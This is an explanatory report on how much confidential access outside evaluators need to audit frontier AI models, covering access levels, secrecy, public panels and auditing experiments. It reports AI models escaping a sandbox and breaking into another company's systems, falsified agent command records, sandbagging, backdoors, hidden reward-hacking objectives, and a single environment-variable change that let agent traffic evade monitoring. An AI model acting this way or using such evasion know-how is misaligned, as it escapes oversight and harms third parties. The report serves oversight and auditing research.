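# Giving outside expert advisers access to confidential information about frontier AI models

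## What outside advisers ask to see and why developers withhold it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governments, the public and the companies themselves want to know how dangerous these models are, and they rely partly on outside advisers, who are experts the developer does not employ. These advisers may sit on a government panel, test models for an evaluation organisation or investigate an incident. Much of their work is checking a developer's claims, for example that its model could not help an amateur make a biological weapon, or that its staff would notice if AI agents inside the company misbehaved. The developer holds nearly all the evidence needed to check these claims.

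According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail for a reader to work out whether the result holds outside the test or whether the company softened a bad finding. OpenAI, for instance, reported that its monitoring left out less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on those tests (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*), and nobody could have found that gap from the percentage OpenAI reported.

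### What each kind of evidence could answer

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model, so developers guard the weights closely. An adviser rarely needs a copy, but may need to inspect the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes as it runs. Both can provide evidence of abilities or behaviors that the model's answers do not reveal, such as a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase, or sandbagging, the deliberate underperformance on a test.

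Checkpoints are saved copies of a model from different points in its training. An adviser could compare them to find out when a bad tendency appeared, and whether later training removed it or only made it harder to see. In one training run of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model remarked that it might be under test rose from 2% to over 20%. An adviser with access to only the released version could not trace such a change. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), adds that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release.

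Unpublished evaluation results would show whether the developer released only its best scores and how hard it tried to draw out the model's dangerous abilities. Some developers report results only with safeguards on, which makes a model look safer than it would be if someone bypassed them.

Advisers also ask to see the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and that developers often hide from users. It can help an evaluator tell whether a model was unable to do something dangerous or declined to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that monitors with access to an agent's reasoning caught 80% of misbehaviour on average, against 52% without it. But training can make this evidence less reliable. Anthropic disclosed that a configuration error had made rewards depend partly on the reasoning text in 8% of training episodes, which gives a model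 an incentive to write reasoning that looks good. An adviser who had the chains of thought but not the training records could not discover this error.

Advisers can use training data to assess what dangerous material a model has had the chance to learn. They can also examine the tasks and scoring rules used in reinforcement learning to see what conduct the developer rewarded, deliberately or by accident.

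Advisers could use monitoring logs to check whether safeguards work on real traffic, who reviews the warnings and how soon, and incident records to study cases where safeguards failed. Neither source is fully reliable. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. They also found techniques for falsifying the record of an agent's commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. An adviser who received only a summary that left out these problems would not know how far to trust it.

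Finally, advisers ask to see records of internal decisions, including minutes, risk assessments and the reasons for a release. An adviser could learn from these whether a company followed its own rules when a deadline was near. Brundage and colleagues would add records of computing power use, because a large training run that the company never mentioned would show up in them.

### Levels of access

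*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed scheme for describing access to models. It separates three things that negotiations tend to lump together: what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has. For the first, it uses a scale common in the field. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on the evaluator's own data). White-box access gives the evaluator the activations and the gradients, which guide changes to the weights. The paper then combines the three dimensions into access levels.

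| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including checkpoints, chains of thought and versions without safety training or filters | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over sampling | Adds activations, gradients and full access to safety filters |
| Information | System prompt, outline of training topics, performance of safeguards, bare assertions about internal tests | Adds detailed methods of internal tests and settings of the deployed system | Adds full internal reports and transcripts, breakdown of training data, filter thresholds |
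| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The step from AL1 to AL2 makes rare dangerous answers much easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only ask and read needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it once, since 0.9999 to the power of 30,000 is about 0.05. An evaluator with log-probabilities, the model's own figures for how likely each next piece of text is, can calculate the chance of that answer directly. White-box methods go further and have proved the most useful for finding hidden behaviour in open models, but as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed one. They thought companies could clearly provide AL2. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude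 Sonnet 4.5, which fell short of even AL1 in at least that respect.

Advisers need information, access to the model, and time, and more of one does not make up for a lack of another. A full description of the training data will not expose most backdoors to an adviser who can only chat with the model, and a thousand pages of test reports are of little use to one who has only four days.

Unlike the forms of access described above, employee-level access extends to the company around the model. It gives outsiders access to systems, documents and staff comparable to that of the developer's own researchers. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found that changing a single environment variable (a setting on the machine where the agent runs) caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, making it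 much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Even white-box access to the model would not have revealed it, because the flaw was in the monitoring system.

Staff can tell an evaluator which written procedures they follow in practice and which they skip, and the evaluator can compare their answers with the documents. But evaluators with access to staff may still lack access to the model. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research worked on site for six days with transcripts and with staff to question, but could not query the model involved in the break-in. The label "employee-level" therefore needs checking against the list of what the evaluator may open. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements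 but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Developers also have other reasons, some better than others.

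Developers' strongest objection is that they could lose trade secrets to rivals. Reuters (2026), in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, cited two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry proprietary information to competitors. The fear is reasonable, because much of a developer's lead comes from know-how that a visitor can pick up in conversation and that no search at the door will find. But the developers' own engineers know far more and can move straight to a competitor, whereas a contract can make an evaluator wait before joining one. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, conclude that evaluators under strict enough terms might pose less of a risk than employees do. Evaluators also have their own confidentiality rules. METR (2026), for example, sorts information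 into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation.

I find the harder problem elsewhere.

Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an adviser needs to judge the risk can be what a developer regards as its crucial intellectual property. For example, reinforcement learning tasks are among a developer's most valuable methods, but an adviser would need to look at them to find rewards that encourage cheating. Showing the adviser only a sample of tasks helps, because a competitor would gain little from a few tasks compared with the whole collection. One measure under discussion, a ban on embedding at two companies at once, would protect secrets but spread a small pool of qualified evaluators more thinly.

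Theft of the weights would be a more serious and irreversible loss. That risk is a strong reason not to send copies to outsiders or allow careless remote access, because attackers often get in with stolen credentials. It is a much weaker reason to refuse inspection, since evaluators can run many white-box tests at the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Other industries have long used clean rooms for similar purposes. Some risk remains, because a determined evaluator could use detailed outputs to reconstruct parts of a model's design.

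Secrecy about dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards protects the public as well as the company. A transcript of a biological test may name pathogens and methods, and a report on a safety filter may show how to get past it. These risks are a reason not to publish such details, but they don't justify withholding them from every adviser. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given government testers in Britain and the United States details of their safeguards, including known vulnerabilities. The developer has to trust the recipient's security, however, and a version of a model without safety training is dangerous in the wrong hands.

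Privacy is a narrower reason to withhold information. It applies to logs, which contain what users typed, and to internal messaging channels, which mix safety discussions with personal matters, but it offers little reason to withhold test scores or the minutes of a release decision. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law limits access to some datasets, and that export controls may keep certain information from foreign nationals, which could include members of an international panel. Automated graders can read large numbers of conversations and report totals, so that a person has to read only a small sample.

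Developers also withhold information because a true finding could harm them with investors or in court. Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings when they negotiated with evaluators. Courts can also force a company to hand over an assessment, as when a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to produce a security consultant's report on a breach of its systems. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers will largely have to accept this risk, since an assessment that could never uncover anything improper would assure nobody. They concede that while assessments are voluntary, a company that accepts one takes on legal risks that it could avoid by refusing. One remedy they mention is a clause that lets the developer withdraw before publication. That would reassure developers, but the reports that were published would then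 be disproportionately favourable.

### Where the duty of silence comes from

Most evaluators keep silent because they have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to pass on the information they receive. The party that shared the information can enforce the agreement or waive it. The terms vary, and outsiders rarely see them. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Reuters saw one contract that allows review firms to publish confidential details without the company's consent.

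Confidentiality statutes bind people because of the posts they hold, whether or not they have signed an agreement with the developer. Officials and experts who join a government temporarily, such as special government employees in the United States, may face dismissal or prosecution if they reveal a company's trade secrets. These statutes usually allow disclosures that another law requires.

Governments classify information when they decide that releasing it would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a task that requires the information may see it. A developer cannot release an adviser's classified findings on its own authority, even if it wants them published.

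### Seeing, judging and publishing

Seeing evidence, reaching a judgement on it and publishing the reasons are separate powers, and a promise of "access" guarantees an adviser only the first. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could pass that statement on to readers, but it could not judge the results because it had not seen them.

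Outside advisers need time, expertise and freedom to choose their methods if they are to judge what they see. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Apollo Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), proposes organising the work around specific safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. This at least makes it clear when an evaluator has reviewed a lot of material without settling any of the claims.

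METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports shows why an adviser's reasons matter as much as its conclusion. Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. After receiving non-public material from Anthropic, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found that the evidence in the report was not enough to establish it. METR relied instead on later evidence, including its own tests of the model. If METR had been free to publish only that it agreed, readers would have thought it was endorsing Anthropic's argument.

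In the autumn of 2026, the companies and evaluators fought over who controlled publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Yet two sources told Reuters that, until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that reviewers could say when it had made large cuts.

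A company with the right to sign off on a report can stop it because it dislikes the conclusion. A right to remove secrets is narrower, provided that the evaluator may tell readers whether the missing passages matter. Charnock and colleagues recommend that arrangement, and METR has used it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to internal models, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment on this, but not the developers'.

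## Panels that judge frontier models from public evidence

Many of the experts who advise governments on frontier models have not signed an agreement with a developer or seen any confidential information. They rely on what developers, testers and academics publish. How much they can learn from this material is the baseline for judging what confidential access adds.

### Two international panels

The governments that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a regular review of the science. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the other independent experts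 had full discretion over the content, which protects them from a government that dislikes a finding. However, they have no legal power over developers, so they can only ask companies for evidence.

The experts synthesise existing evidence and do not test models themselves. They report, for example, that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because the companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The experts could not rerun those tests on the versions without safeguards.

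According to a summary by CADE, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, Bengio and colleagues warn that tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves in use, and that developers often keep key information proprietary. More access would do a lot to solve the problem of proprietary information, but little to make the tests more reliable, which is a scientific problem. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose measures that don't work, while governments that wait for strong evidence may act too late. Part of this dilemma is avoidable because developers already have some of the missing evidence.

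The UN General Assembly founded its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and serve from February 2026 to February 2029. Digital Watch reported in *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* that the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates and that they serve in a personal capacity. Under the founding resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), they write an annual summary report and any thematic briefs they think necessary, and elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The panel synthesises and analyses existing research, so its reports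 will usually lack whatever developers leave out of the published record. Members who learned a company's secrets through a job could not normally publish them.

The resolution does not oblige private companies to give the panel anything. The panel also cannot count on the United States, where most frontier developers are based, to press them for information. The Inquirer reported that when the General Assembly appointed the members, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

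### What developers put on the record

Panels without access depend heavily on system cards and risk reports, which developers write about themselves. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes how the model was tested and what safeguards it has. In a risk report, the developer argues that its models pose a particular level of danger and gives evidence for that claim.

Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily, but since January 2026 California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has made some disclosure compulsory. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must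 also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. They may do this in a system card.

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. The developer therefore first decides what is necessary to redact. The five-year rule mainly helps investigators, since outside advisers get no right to read the full text. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

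Other limits in the act probably keep more information from panels than redaction does. Because the act requires summaries, a developer can omit most of the detail of a test without redacting a word. Developers also don't have to publish test results until they release a model. For models in internal use, large developers send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public cannot obtain them under California's public records law.

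### Checking Anthropic's claims about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure important software. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a critic who objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves, and that it was unclear under what conditions it had found vulnerabilities and how much people had helped. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe.

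Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the dispute in June 2026 in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, using all the public evidence it could find. By then, that evidence included Anthropic's own figures and benchmark scores, as well as tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute reported continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model breaks into a system to find hidden text, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Anyone could read these results, but the institute could produce them only because it had access to a restricted model, and reviews based on public evidence often depend on someone else's access in this way.

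Epoch AI found that the jump in exploit development, the work of turning a known flaw into a working attack, was real and large. Mythos Preview reached a level of skill at this that models improving at the earlier pace would have reached about seven months later. Public evidence could support this conclusion because an exploit either works or it doesn't, and because results from earlier models were available for comparison.

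The reviewers could not settle how much better Mythos was in practice at finding flaws. Newly recorded vulnerabilities spiked after Glasswing, but according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, spending on the search had surged at the same time. An organisation that spent ten times as much as before and found five times as many flaws would be finding half as many per dollar. To separate the model's skill from the budget, a reviewer would want to know how much computing power went into each confirmed flaw, and what an older model would have found in the same code with the same budget. Anthropic and its partners could produce those figures, but a reader could not work them out from the vulnerability counts.

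One review of one model, using only public evidence, confirmed half of a developer's claim and left the other half unresolved. Better statistical methods would not have settled it, because the missing figures were about how the developer conducted the search.

### Mathematical results that outsiders can check

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The papers concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have built encryption on lattice problems that they believe even a quantum computer could not solve in a reasonable time. One paper presents a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. Two US standards, ML-KEM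 and ML-DSA, rely on structured lattices. The other three papers support the security of lattice systems, especially those built on unstructured lattices.

Anthropic published proofs that a computer can check in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, so readers can know that the theorems hold without trusting the company or the model. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, explains that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the formal statement means what the reader thinks it means. People must still judge that, as well as whether a theorem has any practical importance. Knodel (2026) makes the related point in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a mathematical assumption behind a cryptographic system does not necessarily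 break the system.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of 21 cryptographers, examined whether the attack matters in practice. A structured lattice of this kind has *k* blocks of size *n*. When *k* is fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. However, the standards keep *n* at 256 and increase *k* for more security, which also raises the exponent in the running time. The group used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need. Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far from feasible. The group expected the new attack to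 improve, but left open whether it would ever threaten a practical system.

The group's assessment says that Anthropic sent the results to "several of us" on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Anthropic sent drafts to the US government on the same day, as Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written news article from Basis Desk, cites Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, as saying that about 20 lattice specialists had met at MIT and that Anthropic then distributed a package of roughly 26 results. The group describes receiving mathematics but does not mention any access to the model.

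The terms are much less clear. Neither the assessment nor the group's website mentions a non-disclosure agreement, payment, or a right for Anthropic to review the text. The website lists the members as serving in a personal capacity. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, announced the group's existence and then called it independent of the company. At that time the group had not explained how it chose incidents, how it would publish findings or whether it had any formal authority. The secret leaked inadvertently, which Drake blamed on a circle of reviewers that was too large and that used Slack, a workplace chat service. During the wait, people on social media falsely claimed that someone had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems.

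The unknown terms do little damage here, because anyone with the training can compare the assessment with the papers. In most assessments they would be a serious weakness, since readers could not tell what the developer had been able to remove. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, made such a comparison for the security firm Trail of Bits a day after publication. Ryan found that the attack gains its advantage only for extremely large *n*, whereas the standards use 256, 512 or 1,024, and likewise concluded that the standards remained unbroken. Early access gave the group a head start, but others could check its evidence for themselves.

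Anthropic also said it had found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. The group counted this in favour of unstructured lattices. But its value as evidence depends on how thoroughly the model searched, which no theorem can show and only Anthropic knows.

### Findings too dangerous to publish

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These findings are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to them and are not publishing their methods. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

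Outsiders cannot check either reassurance and have only indirect evidence that the findings are serious. The National Security Agency called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography on 2 December, and the companies say the government was referring to these discoveries. Both companies have also brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027, an expense they would be unlikely to take on for a trivial result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, inferred that current systems are less secure than people had expected. His inference is reasonable, but nobody can work out from an official warning which systems are weak or how much an attack would cost.

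The companies have good reason to keep quiet, but their silence means outsiders can most easily check the least dangerous findings. The lattice attack was far too slow to use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES, neither of which affected any system in use. The company published those results in detail, but the public got a one-page statement about the findings that concerned cryptography people rely on every day.

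### What public evidence can settle

Public evidence can confirm a claim with little reliance on the developer's honesty when the developer publishes something others can test. Examples include a formal proof, a working exploit for a flaw that has since been fixed, and a benchmark score that others can reproduce on the released model.

Refuting a claim can take even less evidence. If a company states that its safeguards block all instructions for making a certain weapon, a single user who gets such instructions from the public version disproves the claim. Outsiders can also compare a company's documents and may find that its system card shows it skipped a test it promised in its framework. But failing to find a counterexample proves little, especially with black-box access. Researchers have measured in experiments how much black-box access limits an examiner.

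Other claims concern what a developer did or failed to find, for example that it searched hard for a dangerous ability, that a model rather than a larger budget produced a result, or that staff would notice a misbehaving agent. A panel with only public evidence can usually conclude only that the evidence doesn't support such claims, and the truth may be better or worse than the evidence suggests. METR came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested after seeing examples that the company had withheld from a published risk report.

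A panel without access can still name the records that would settle a question. For example, the cryptographers urged AI companies to disclose what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had devoted to each.

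## Experiments on how much access an outside examiner needs

Until early 2024, outside examiners of the leading closed models mostly had black-box access, which meant asking the model questions and reading its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that such examinations were not rigorous enough for the role that new laws were about to give them. Without further assumptions, no finite number of black-box queries can prove that a model has no failures. The paper argued that white-box access would let examiners use gradients to search for harmful inputs, study the model's internal representations, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities that safety training had hidden but not removed. It also called for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own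 tests.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treated black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and left open when an examiner needs more. They pointed out that black-box access exposes less of the developer's property and works on any kind of model. They also said its results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This is true only if the model cannot tell a test from real use, and some recent models can.

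Since then, researchers have built models with known flaws and measured how often examiners with different access find them.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

A developer that refuses to show a model's internals might still agree to a million free queries. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much an examiner would lose by accepting queries in place of access to the internals. They note that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not query the main model involved, and they take this as a sign that nobody has settled how much authority an examiner should have.

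They use a probe, a neural network trained to carry out one particular audit, as a stand-in for the examiner. They train it with a fixed amount of access, data and computing power, score it on examples it has not seen, and repeat this for every combination of the three. Access starts with the model's final answer, then adds the raw scores behind the answer, then the hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), beginning with the one nearest the output. Data is measured by the number of queries, and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe. Combinations that score equally well form a level curve, like a contour line on a map. If the curve slopes, the examiner can make up for less of one resource with more of another. If it runs parallel to the axis for a resource, more of that resource doesn't help. The scores are lower bounds, since a better method might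 do more with the same resources.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's response to a different input? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Models examined | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
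| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The fairness gap is the absolute difference between a classifier's average prediction for one group of people and its average for another. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers with gaps of many sizes and used the probe to estimate each gap. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small improvement is roughly what one would expect, because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs, which an examiner can already see.

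Access mattered far more for detecting manipulated answers, where a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's response to a different input. The researchers made the swap hard to spot by choosing the nearest input that got the opposite prediction with similar confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe given only predictions stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. Successively adding access to the raw score, the last hidden layer, the middle layer and the first hidden layer raised the average AUROC by 0.08, 0.06, almost nothing and 0.05, to roughly 0.7. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

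An adviser who queries a model through the developer's own servers is in a similar position, since the developer could be using a different model or prompt. In the experiment, though, the dishonest developer passed on real activations for the wrong input. A developer that invented activations might evade a probe like this one, although Goyal and colleagues expect it to be harder to fake many consistent layers than a single answer.

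The lie-detection experiment used transcripts in which a user asks whether a statement is true and hidden instructions sometimes tell the model to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe reached 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With all 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

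The results behind these averages varied widely between models. With only the reply text, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model on which extra transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. A rule about how much access examiners need could easily be wrong for other models if it were based on tests of just one.

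The experiment probably overstates how much access helps in detecting lies of this kind. The probe received the text only as a compressed count of its words, and a reply was classed as a lie only if it was wrong about a statement the model otherwise got right. A person with a reference book could catch many of those lies without seeing any activations.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With all the data and full access, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they gave in neutral conditions, it fell to 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More transcripts usually made results on new kinds of lies slightly worse, and access to the hidden layers also made them worse in that setting, perhaps because the probe had learned to recognise the instruction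 to lie rather than lying itself. An adviser looking for deception in a frontier model would not know in advance what kind to expect, so 0.67 is a more relevant figure than 0.99.

Goyal and colleagues say that their curves do not represent all audits. The classifiers had only five inputs and three small hidden layers, and the probes could not base each query on the previous answer, whereas a human examiner would. The contour plots show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how well every combination performs. None of the tasks resembles checking whether a model could help build a weapon. Still, an examiner could replace access with queries in the first task but not at all in the second, which is a good reason to decide what question an audit must answer and only then negotiate over access.

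### Finding a hidden objective

The probes were trained to detect one known thing, but advisers often have to find out what is wrong with a model before they can measure it. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a secret objective, a form of reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score rather than what the people who set the task wanted. They used documents describing the behaviour to help instil the objective, then trained the model to conceal it. The objective produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips, and the auditors had to find the single objective behind them. *AuditBench*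 (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that access to the weights and the training data was enough for success, while the team that could only query the model through an API, a programming interface, failed.

This is the result people most often cite in favour of deeper access, but only one team worked without that access, and teams differ in skill. The result also cannot show how much of the benefit came from the weights and how much from the training data.

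Later reruns with AI investigators help to separate them. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate activations into something a person can read. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the training data search were key to finding the objective. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

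In May 2026, Anthropic tested an AI auditor that had no access to the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool made from two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. With this tool, the auditor found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without it, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Anthropic explained that the older tools had worked by leading auditors back to the training data that caused the behaviour.

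So access to the training data probably accounted for much of the success in the original game, and a team with only the weights might have struggled too. These games support Casper and colleagues' case for outside-the-box access more strongly than their other claims. However, a real developer may have no such clues in its training data to show, because bad data can be very rare or a bad tendency may have no specific data behind it.

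The evidence for reading a model's internals is weaker. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator made 16 attempts to identify each model's behaviour with each set of tools, and ended each attempt with ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. A helper model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools, which use the model's internals, raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. They lowered success by almost four percentage points on models that the researchers had trained most thoroughly not to confess.

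Some tools produced so much noise that they distracted the investigator from questions that would have worked. Others produced good evidence that the investigator failed to interpret. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool that breaks activations into readable features found some related to the format of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator or a human specialist might use the same evidence better.

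The black-box tools in this experiment also needed more access than a public chat window offers. An examiner can have the model continue plain text, or write the first words of the model's reply, only if the developer allows control over the format of the input. The result therefore supports a broader form of black-box access than the kind any customer has.

All these percentages depend on how the researchers planted the flaw. In AuditBench, average success ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on the training method. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box auditors did better on models that more readily put their planted bias into words (correlation 0.79). Nobody knows which kind of model with a planted flaw most resembles a frontier model whose flaw arose unintentionally.

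### Models that underperform or sabotage

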